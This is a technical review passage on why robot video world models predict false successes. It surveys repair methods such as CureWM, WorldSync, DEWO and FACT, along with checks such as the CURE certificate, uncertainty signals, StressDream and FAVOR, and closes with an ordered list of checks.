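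A model could score well by learning that severe alterations usually fail. To check for this, Xu and colleagues compared successes and failures with the same alteration at the same strength. The average AUC still rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model had learned more than the effect of severity. However, most of the demonstrations behind the test sequences appeared in the original training data. Only 53 of the 484 failures came from demonstrations outside that data. Optimism on those 53 fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

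The predicted images improved much less than the values. On the first 231 test failures, the share with a value above 0.5 fell from 72.7% to 28.1%, while the share with an image that looked like a success fell only from 55.8% to 45.0%. For wrist tilts, 82% of the images still looked like successes after the repair. The same network could give an action a low value and still generate an image of it working, so a planner that scores images would benefit less from the repair than one that uses the values.

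#### Results on a robot arm

The physical test used Ctrl-World and a Franka arm that had to pick up a cup and place it. CureWM trained on 90 failed replays, 24 successful replays and 31 unaltered successes. The baseline trained for just as long on only the 31 unaltered successes. Xu and colleagues then judged whether each prediction for a failing sequence was closer in a latent space to the recorded success or the recorded failure.

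Over two evaluations with 15 failing sequences each, 27 of the baseline's 30 predictions were closer to the success than to the failure, compared with 10 for CureWM and 12 for a second CureWM model. Human raters saw a clearer improvement. In the first evaluation, a majority judged that the model showed success for eight of the 15 failing sequences before the repair and for none afterwards. Of five successful sequences, they judged that the model showed three correctly before the repair and all five afterwards, so the repaired model had not simply started predicting failure every time, though five sequences is a small sample.

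CureWM also had more varied data than the baseline, with 145 recordings against 31. When the 24 successful replays were added to the baseline's data, all 15 of its predictions in the first evaluation still resembled successes, which suggests that the failures made most of the difference. A bigger limitation is that three of the four alterations used on the robot failed every time, so the test can't show whether the model distinguishes a grip that is too weak from one that is weaker than usual but good enough.

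### Why less optimism is not enough

A model that predicts failure for every action has no optimism bias, but a planner can't use it to choose between actions. The LIBERO results show a similar pattern. CureWM's altered replays came only from LIBERO-Goal, so the other three rows of the table also show how well the repair transfers. Each cell gives the baseline result, then CureWM's. A false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less.

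| Test set | Optimism | AUC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.5% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.8% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-10, both models predict failure for almost everything, and their values can't separate successes from failures. Optimism alone hides this problem and makes even the baseline look good, because a model that almost always predicts failure is rarely too optimistic. The values are probably low because the model learns to discount a success by a factor of 0.99 per step, and LIBERO-10 tasks are long. Even a certain success has a value below 0.5 if it is more than 69 steps away. A lower cut-off would remove many of the false alarms, but with an AUC of 0.493, it would also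 miss about the same share of the failures.

Wrong labels can also make a worse model look better if developers check only its optimism on the training failures. Xu and colleagues trained a version with every altered replay labeled a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures in its training set, this version was less optimistic than CureWM (10.3% against 16.9%), but it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147. On new sequences, its optimism was 57.9%, and the average gap between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for CureWM.

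### Which failures help

Collecting a robot's own failures seems simpler than manufacturing them. To compare the two, Xu and colleagues ran the released policy 8,000 times on LIBERO-Goal and collected 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful replays and the same training time.

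| Training data | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data only | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With the policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With failures from altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures reduced optimism from 79.3% to 66.9%, but most of the change was a general drop, of 0.038 for successful actions and 0.049 for failing ones. With the altered demonstrations, the drop was almost entirely in failing actions.

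One explanation is that an altered demonstration matches its original up to the intervention, which isolates the effect of the change. None of the policy's own failures began with exactly the same action as a successful attempt. But the test also favoured the altered demonstrations, because the test failures came from the same six alterations at the same strengths. A model trained on a policy's own failures might be better at predicting that policy's later failures, but this comparison didn't test that.

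Successful replays also seem to reduce optimism. Optimism was 30% to 43% with the full method, compared with 43% to 49% over two training runs without successful replays. When successful replays of other demonstrations were used instead, it was 45% to 60%. The full method's advantage is therefore likely but could be small.

When researchers can't restore a scene and try again, they can look for approximate pairs in existing recordings. *WorldGuide* (2026) takes a segment of a successful attempt, finds failures of the same task that began at about the same time, and picks the one whose learned features are most similar. It also cuts each failed recording shortly after the failure begins, because long stretches of retrying can interfere with training. These pairs are easier to collect, but the two attempts may differ in other ways, such as how full the carton was.

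Training on failures can also narrow the gap between a model's accuracy on successful and failed attempts. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* reports that existing models predict failed attempts clearly less accurately than successful ones, while its own model predicts both about equally well. The accuracy measures compare whole predictions with recordings, so they are less informative about whether the predicted outcome is right.

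### Transfer and control

CureWM's repair transfers only partly. It raised the AUC by about 0.11 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.12 on LIBERO-Object without any altered replays from those sets, but did not raise it on LIBERO-10. Transfer between types of alteration was also inconsistent. In one group of tests, when Xu and colleagues left weak grips out of the replays, optimism about weak grips still fell from 60% to 24% in one training run and 40% in another. When they left out wrist tilts, optimism about wrist tilts rose from 58% to 70% in both runs. On the real arm, repairing the model on the cup task did not help it predict failures at picking up a cube.

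Better prediction did not improve control either. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training for one can damage the other. On RoboCasa, 5,000 steps of training with altered grasps increased the value gap from 0.017 to 0.067, but the robot's success at opening a drawer fell from 28 of 30 attempts to 17, and at closing a double door from 30 to 23. After 20,000 steps, success had recovered to 26 and 29, but the gap had shrunk to 0.034.

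Adding altered drawer and door replays gave the best failure detection, with an AUC of 0.839 on new attempts, compared with 0.634 for the released model. The robot then opened the drawer in 25 of 30 attempts and closed the door in 26 of 30, no better than before the repair.

Best-of-N selection uses the repaired values more directly. The robot generates several candidate actions and executes the one with the highest value. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant benefit. This may be because candidates from one policy tend to be alike, whereas the repair taught the model to recognize deliberately spoiled commands. They did not test whether the repaired model ranks policies more accurately.

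### Training on the difference between two futures

With CureWM, the network has to learn on its own that two recordings differ because of their actions. WorldSync, a training method from Chen and colleagues, builds the comparison into the loss, using pairs of recordings with the same starting image and instruction but different actions.

Let x_A and x_B be the two real videos in compressed form and ε the noise. The network's task is to estimate the noise minus the video, so the correct answers are ε − x_A and ε − x_B. The researchers give it the same pure noise in both cases, and call its two estimates v_A and v_B. If both are correct, the noise cancels:

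v_A − v_B = (ε − x_A) − (ε − x_B) = x_B − x_A

The intervention-effect loss penalizes any departure from this:

L = ‖(v_A − v_B) − (x_B − x_A)‖²

Starting from pure noise matters because at lower noise levels the network's input still contains traces of the real video, so the network can partly infer the outcome without using the commands. With pure noise, the commands are the only input that differs between A and B.

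For example, a firm grip might lift a carton 20 cm while a cap pinch leaves it on the table. If the model predicts 20 cm for both, the loss is large because the predicted difference is zero and the real difference is 20 cm. If it predicts 30 cm and 10 cm, both predictions are 10 cm too high, but the loss is zero because their difference is right. In general, the loss depends only on the difference between the model's two errors, so it penalizes ignoring the action but not overestimating both outcomes by the same amount. WorldSync also keeps the ordinary video loss, which does penalize such overestimates.

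WorldSync's two other parts are broader training data, which includes actions that experts would not take, and a small network that predicts the future position of the robot's hands from the video model's internal signals. This encourages the video model to represent the motion in those signals. Developers discard the small network after training. The researchers tested the parts on ten simulated tasks, using the integrity-gated error from their WorldEcho benchmark and the path error of the hands alone.

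| Training | Gated error (m) | Path error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert actions only | 0.0352 | 0.0314 |
| Broader actions | 0.0264 | 0.0204 |
| Broader actions, intervention-effect loss | 0.0214 | 0.0176 |
| Broader actions, hand prediction | 0.0232 | 0.0172 |
| All three | 0.0193 | 0.0138 |

The broader data cut the gated error by 25%, and the intervention-effect loss cut it by a further 19%. On the full set of 50 tasks, though, WorldSync barely beat DreamDojo, the best existing model trained on the same broader data (0.0234 against 0.0237). Another existing model, Cosmos-Predict2.5, had a lower path error. Neither measure tracks the objects, so it is unknown whether WorldSync predicts fewer false successes.

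*OnlineWM* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea in Minecraft. Its software runs several actions from the same game state, then trains the model towards the real result of one action and away from the most similar alternative. Adding this comparison raised the share of actions the model followed correctly from 39.3% to 42.5% and cut errors in the camera's rotation by 19%. These are also measures of movement, so the evidence that comparing futures helps is stronger for following commands than for predicting outcomes.

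#### Robots trained inside the model

Chen and colleagues also used WorldSync to improve robot policies. The policy practised inside the world model, and they trained it on the imagined attempts that passed two automatic checks, along with real successes and demonstrations. One check tested for progress on the task and the other for agreement between the video and the commands. They had reason to be careful, because when they reproduced an earlier version of this procedure with Ctrl-World on a simulated task, the policy's success rate fell from 59% to 46% and then to 14%.

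The improved procedure was run with WorldSync and with a version of Ctrl-World trained on expert actions. The table gives success rates on real robots, with 25 trials each.

| Task | Initial policy | After Ctrl-World | After WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cups | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Pack and tape a box | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Move bread from a toaster | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Put pens in a holder | 72% | 64% | 88% |

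The difference on each task is three to six trials, but the totals are 78 successes against 61 in 100 trials, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. It is unknown how much of the gap comes from the new loss, because WorldSync also had the broader data.

### Labelling the outcome

A third approach labels each recording with its outcome. *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization* (DEWO) adds the words "Successful execution" or "Failed execution" to the instruction. To find examples, the software goes back through a failed attempt in simulation, restores the scene at regular intervals and runs the policy ten times from each point. From the last point where any run succeeds, it keeps the shortest successful run and the original failure. The network learns video from both but actions only from the successful run.

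Giving a model outcome labels can easily bring back the problem of the two grips. Given the commands and the success label, the model should show the carton rising for both the firm grip and the cap pinch. With the failure label, it should show the carton dropping for both, so neither label helps a planner choose between the grips.

The forecast that a planner needs combines the two:

p(s′ | s, a) = p(G | s, a) · p(s′ | s, a, G) + [1 − p(G | s, a)] · p(s′ | s, a, not G)

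Success and failure labels let a network predict what would happen in each case, but they don't give p(G | s, a), the probability that the action succeeds. A planner should therefore use forecasts made without a label, and use the success label only to propose actions. This works only if the network was also trained on unlabelled examples that include failures in realistic proportions.

DEWO follows the first half of this advice, since it applies the success label only to actions. But in its adaptation training, the plain instruction appears only with successes. The network trains on complete successful attempts without a label, and the software also removes the label from 10% of the selected successes, while the 134 failed clips always keep theirs. As a result, the plain instruction, which is meant to be neutral, also biases the model toward success. Removing some of the failure labels too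 would help, provided that the mix of unlabeled successes and failures matched how often the robot really fails.

The same gap limits what we can learn about an action from the labels. Suppose the robot uses the two grips equally often and succeeds half the time overall. The firm grip makes up 90% of the successes and 50% of all attempts, so its success rate is 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.5 = 90%. If the unlabelled data contain only successes, the ratio of each grip's share of the successes to its share of the unlabelled data is 1 (0.9 / 0.9 for the firm grip and 0.1 / 0.1 for the pinch), which doesn't measure how often either grip succeeds. The DEWO paper acknowledges that its ratio is not the true probability of success.

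None of this directly undermines DEWO's control method, since the robot doesn't choose actions by comparing predicted videos. In the main versions, the video prediction doesn't take the executed action as an input. The paper reports that adding successful and failed videos to the training lowered video prediction error by 33% on one task and 18% on another. But all 557 validation episodes were successful, so this is not evidence that the model predicts failures better.

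The effect on control was mixed. Over five simulated tasks with a dexterous hand, DEWO raised one model's average success rate from 64.5% to 81.2%, but another's only from 80.7% to 82.3%, which could be chance. On a glasses-folding task, constant guidance towards success lowered the success rate from 73.3% to 52.0%, compared with 77.3% when the system used guidance only after progress had stalled.

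### Learning from failures without imitating them

FACT, the model that gained most from DEWO, has its own way of using failures. *FACT* (2026), by Peng, Liang and colleagues, describes a world-action model that first generates an action, then uses it to predict the video and a value for task progress. The model needs no label because the action specifies which future to predict. A planner can supply a candidate action and read the predicted video and value.

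For each recording, the training loss has the form

L = m · L_action + L_video + L_value

where m is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one. Setting m to zero is called masking. If a robot pinched the cap and dropped the carton, the network learns that this pinch leads to a drop and a low value, but it does not learn to pinch.

*FACT* reports in its abstract that the model improves as failure data are added and predicts fewer false successes for bad actions. The DEWO experiments independently tested how this kind of training affects control. Further training on a robot's own attempts, with the mask, raised FACT's average success rate from 64.5% to 70.1% but lowered that of another model, FastWAM, from 80.7% to 76.1%. FastWAM's video prediction doesn't receive the executed action, so it can learn from a failed recording that a task sometimes fails, but not which action caused the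 failure. That may explain the difference, although two other training methods also made FastWAM worse.

Xu and colleagues tried masking with CureWM. On LIBERO-Goal, masking made the results only slightly worse. Optimism rose from 30.2% to 32.9%, and the value gap fell from 0.282 to 0.258. On RoboCasa, after 5,000 steps, it brought successes at closing the double door back up from 23 of 30 attempts to all 30, but raised successes at opening the drawer only from 17 to 20. It also halved the value gap. Imitating failed actions was therefore probably part of the reason the repair hurt control, but the drawer result suggests it was not the only one.

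## Checks before and during use

Someone who can't retrain a simulator can still find out when not to rely on it. Some checks need only the model, and others need its training recordings. The last check needs a moving robot, so it finds an error only after the robot has acted on the wrong prediction.

### How well the recordings cover a choice

The optimizer's curse does the most harm when some of a planner's estimates are unreliable and the planner doesn't know which. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, present CURE, a method that uses the training recordings to find out. It limits regret, which is how much worse the planner's choice turns out than the best available action:

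regret ≤ ε · ‖α_best − α_chosen‖ + E[û_best − û_chosen]

Here û is the value the model predicts for an action, such as its chance of lifting a carton, and E averages over scenes. The model error ε is the typical error in those values on the recordings. It excludes any error that is the same for every action, because such an error can't change which action ranks first. Each α is how often a planner takes an action divided by how often the recordings contain it. The double bars give the root-mean-square size of the difference, which grows when either the best action or the chosen one is rare in the recordings. The first term multiplies model error by a measure of poor coverage. The second term is never positive for a planner that always picks the highest predicted value.

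Nobody knows the best action in advance, so CURE compares the planner's choice with each alternative b:

certificate = (û_chosen − û_b) − ε · ‖α_b − α_chosen‖

The certificate is the choice's predicted lead over an alternative, minus an allowance for error. The choice passes if the certificate is above −τ for every alternative, where τ is the loss the user will tolerate.

The firm grip and the cap pinch from the earlier example have true success rates of 90% and 10%, and τ is set to 0.1. If a share p of the recordings shows the chosen grip and a share q shows the other, the coverage factor is √(1/p + 1/q), which equals 2 when the shares are equal. If the model predicts 0.85 for the firm grip and 0.25 for the pinch, its error ε is 0.1. The certificate for the firm grip is then 0.60 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.40, so it clearly passes.

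Now suppose only 1% of the recordings show a pinch, and the model wrongly predicts 0.95 for it and 0.90 for the firm grip. The planner picks the pinch. With so few pinches to test on, the estimate of ε might stay at 0.1, far too low for this action. But the coverage factor is now about 10, so the certificate is 0.05 − 1.0 = −0.95, and CURE rejects the choice.

#### What the certificate caught

Kim and colleagues tested CURE on simulated pushing, kicking and reaching tasks and on real videos of block pushing. They scaled regret so that the best action scores 0 and a random one averages 1. In the simulated version of Language-Table, the 22% of decisions that passed the certificate had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Selecting the same share by PSNR, a pixel-based measure of video quality, did worse than not selecting at all. The 22% with the highest PSNR had a regret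 of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the others.

Part of that separation comes from pooling models trained on richer and poorer data. Within any one model, the certificate's rank correlation with regret was −0.40, compared with −0.67 across the pooled models, while PSNR's was about −0.03. So the certificate still helps a user who has only one model, though less than the pooled results suggest. The result also held for CogVideoX-2B, a pretrained video model much larger than the 28-million-parameter one in the main tests. Its certified decisions had a regret of 0.016, compared with 0.245 for its uncertified ones.

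The certificate is conservative: it passed only 37% of decisions when a quarter of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, even though the models' regret was already close to zero. When 0.5% of the recordings departed from it, the certificate passed 4%. Generating more videos per action helped little in the 0.5% case. Averaging 16 videos instead of one left regret above 0.68, because averaging removes random error and the model's error was systematic.

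#### What it assumes

The guarantee assumes that the recordings are independent and that the planner chooses one action from a known set and keeps to it for the whole video. It also assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. An operator who grips a carton harder because it feels heavy would break this assumption. For single decisions, CURE skips alternatives that rarely appear in the recordings, so it can approve the best familiar grip even when an unfamiliar one would be better.

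The most serious problem for robot data is deleted failures. If the only recordings left for both grips end in a lift, a model that predicts certain success for both has no measurable error. The certificate is then 0 − 0 = 0, which passes even if the planner has picked the pinch. CURE can correct for actions that are rare in the data, but not for outcomes that someone has removed.

Kim and colleagues also left out Language-Table's instructions, so they didn't test a model that copies from the goal text. In principle the certificate should detect such a model, since a copied success would disagree with every recorded failure, but this again requires recordings of failures.

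### Signs of trouble inside the model

A user without the training recordings can look for signs that a prediction lies outside what the model knows. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, argue that prediction errors concentrate where the training data are thin. They trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 simulated tasks and tested three signals:

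- The software decodes the predicted state into an image, encodes the image again and measures how much the state has changed. A large change suggests a scene unlike those the model knows.
- It measures how much the predicted frame is still shifting in the later steps of noise removal.
- It generates the same prediction from several random starting points and measures how far the results differ.

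All three signals rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the error of the generated video. The signals also detected when the model ignored its actions, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.89. They added little for detecting predictions no better than a frozen image, where their AUCs were 0.92 to 0.94 and the amount of motion alone scored 0.93.

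The signals can also show where new data would help. In ten unfamiliar tasks, the researchers used the first signal to choose actions that the model predicted poorly, ran them in the live simulator, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 50 trajectories per task. The average planning score rose from 0.276 to 0.325, out of a maximum of 1. Trajectories from a human player gave 0.362, while random actions gave 0.228, which is lower than the score with no new data. Each score is based on only three attempts per task.

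#### Would they flag a confident false success?

Re-encoding the predicted video or comparing repeated samples probably won't catch false successes reliably. Hansen and Wang's labels record poor video and ignored actions, neither of which is the same as a false success. Their dynamics model also never received language, so they did not test for wishful bias. Its training data deliberately included random, altered and human-controlled actions, and a model trained almost entirely on successes should show much less uncertainty. When Wan2.2 wrongly showed the milk carton rising, Yang and colleagues found no visual flaw in the video. A model trained mostly on successes has seen clean lifts more than any other outcome, so its image of one should survive re-encoding well, and repeated samples should agree.

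Agreement between samples is weak evidence that a prediction is correct. If a model shows success in 99% of its videos of an action that always fails, 16 samples will all agree on the wrong answer 85% of the time. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of overconfidence in eleven video models on recorded driving scenes. They generated 16 futures for each scene and checked quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. If the samples followed the real odds, the true value would fall outside the range of all 16 in 2/17 (11.8%) of cases, but it did so in 28% to 61%. In one scene, the car ahead braked, but none of the best-performing model's 16 futures showed it braking.

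A trained detector might do better. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) adds a small network that learns to predict which parts of each generated frame will match the recording. On robot videos, the areas it marked as highly uncertain lined up with invented content. But the detector learns from the same kind of recordings as the video model. If those recordings show only successful lifts, it has no examples where the model generates a lift and the recording shows a drop.

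Paired tests can reveal wrong predictions even when a model is confident. *The Flip Test* (2026) gives a model two nearly identical starting images that lead to different outcomes. If the model shows the same outcome for both, at least one prediction is wrong. In one simulated pair, 7 of 11 models showed a ball dropping through a pipe in both videos. In another pair, where the ball should get stuck in one case and roll through in the other, 9 models showed the same result for both.

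### Asking the simulator for a failure

Ordinary samples can also miss a failure that the model can predict. If 5% of its videos of an action show a spill, ten samples will contain no spill about 60% of the time. *StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for such failures directly.

A diffusion model's video depends on its starting noise as well as on the image and commands. StressDream keeps the image and commands fixed and adjusts the noise. The user describes a failure, such as "the coffee beans spill", but this text never reaches the world model. A separate vision-language model watches the generated video and answers whether the failure happened. The software then changes the noise to increase

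log p(yes) − log p(no)

and generates the video again, typically 10 to 20 times.

Without a further constraint, this search would find noise that produces nonsense. StressDream therefore penalizes departures from three properties of ordinary random noise. One is its length as a vector, which is nearly always close to √57,600 = 240 for the 57,600 random numbers that the robot model Ctrl-World starts from. With these penalties, the search made beans spill from an open coffee bag but not from a closed one.

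Seo and colleagues tested the method on 100 real action sequences that had failed, across six tasks. The share of failures that appeared in the generated videos rose from 54% to 94%. They then used the steered videos to choose training examples for a robot policy, giving a tenth of the usual weight to successful demonstrations that the search could turn into failures. The policy's success rate rose from 39% to 71%. Some of those demonstrations had presumably succeeded by luck, so the search helped identify risky habits.

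#### Why this gives no probability

StressDream searches for the worst future that is plausible under the model. Finding a failure this way shows that the model can produce it, but not how often it would happen. In an early test with a simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random, a route counted as dangerous if even one of 10,000 simulated runs hit the forbidden area, so a route that failed once would get the same label as one that failed 9,000 times.

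A search for failure has the two-grips problem in reverse, since it may find a dropped carton for both grips even though the pinch fails far more often. To compare the grips, a user has to count the drops in unsteered videos. That count still only gives the failure rates in the model, and Liu and colleagues' results suggest that these can be far from the real ones.

A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret. Seo and colleagues tried to steer Vista, a driving model, towards a collision before it had trained on any. It couldn't show one, and in one example it made the other vehicle disappear. It could show collisions after training on them. Before their main robot tests, they had also fine-tuned Ctrl-World on both failures and successes. If a developer runs the same search on a model trained only on successes, it may find no failures because the training data had none, rather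 than because the action is safe.

The search is also slow. One 2.5-second driving clip took about 30 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. The software can also raise the judge's score without meaningfully changing the video, so a person should look at the failures it finds.

### Comparing the prediction with the camera

Once the robot moves, its camera shows what actually happens, which a simulator can only predict. *Future Anchored Verification and Online Recovery for World Action Models* (Qin, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes FAVOR, which works with a version of Fast-WAM that first generates a video and then infers the actions. FAVOR keeps the predicted frames and, at regular intervals, compares each with the camera image at that moment.

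A small trained network compares the predicted frame with the camera image. It also receives the commands the robot has just carried out, and it takes earlier mismatches into account so that harmless differences in the picture don't raise an alarm. If the predicted frame shows a bottle in the gripper but the camera shows an empty gripper, FAVOR cancels the remaining actions. A vision-language model then compares the two images and writes a short instruction, such as "pick up the orange juice bottle".

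In simulation, the network separated failed from successful attempts with an AUC of 0.992. With its threshold set to give false alarms on about 5% of successful attempts, it caught 97.1% of failures. A plain pixel comparison, which needs no training, caught 67.6%, so even this simple check is useful. These percentages match counts of 33 and 23 out of 34 failures, which is a small sample.

Recovery worked much less well than detection. On LIBERO, FAVOR raised success from 97.85% to 98.10%, cutting failures from 86 to 76 in 4,000 attempts. On a harder version with altered scenes, success rose from 72.60% to 72.98%, about six more successes in 1,698 attempts. Both gains are small enough to be due to chance. Even a robot that detects nearly every failure still needs a way to undo it, and its policy was trained mainly on attempts that went well.

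The recovery step could also bring wishful bias back. The corrective instruction had little effect on Fast-WAM at first, so Qin and colleagues used classifier-free guidance to strengthen it. In their example, the generated video showed the arm grasping a cup only when the guidance scale reached 5. A video guided that strongly towards the request is a proposal for what the robot could try, and the robot needs the next camera image to check whether the grasp worked.

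FAVOR is well suited to catching false successes, because the camera images won't match the prediction. But the robot has already acted by then, so if the carton has burst, the alarm can only prevent further damage. Comparing predictions with camera images can also miss failures that the model predicted correctly, like those in the *GreenWAM* review, so a system still has to compare the predicted outcome with the task.

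### An order for the checks

The checks work best in order of the resources they need, so that the most demanding ones run only on actions that have passed the others. The first three test the model as a whole, and a developer should repeat them after any further training.

1. Change only the text. Keep the image and commands fixed, and generate videos with the original instruction, with no instruction and with a false one. This costs a few batches of videos and needs no robot if the commands come from a recorded failure. It detects copying from the goal text but misses a success prior.

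2. Change only the action. From the same starting position, use one command sequence that succeeds and one that fails, as Xu and colleagues did. Someone has to run both in a trusted simulator or on the robot to confirm the outcomes, which makes this step slower. It reveals a model that can't tell good actions from bad ones, but only for the kinds of failure in the test.

3. Check the coverage. With access to the training recordings, compute CURE's certificate, or at least count how often similar actions appear and how often they fail. The calculation is cheap next to generating video, but it needs held-out recordings with known outcomes. It will reject many good decisions, and it can approve bad ones if someone has deleted the failures.

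4. Generate several videos of the chosen action without steering. Disagreement between them, or a high reading on one of Hansen and Wang's signals, is a reason to choose another action or ask a person. The cost is a few extra videos per decision, and the last two steps of noise removal and re-encoding need access to the model's internals. Agreement proves little, since every sample can contain the same error.

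5. Search for a failure if a mistake would be costly. Half an hour per clip is too slow for most robots in operation, so this belongs in planning ahead or in testing a policy. The search misses failures that the model never learned, and a failure it does find has no probability attached.

6. Compare the camera with the prediction while the robot moves, and check progress on the task separately. Start with short, reversible movements, such as lifting the carton a centimetre before carrying it across the room. This costs some speed and the occasional false alarm. It can't prevent the first mistake, but it can make that mistake a small one.
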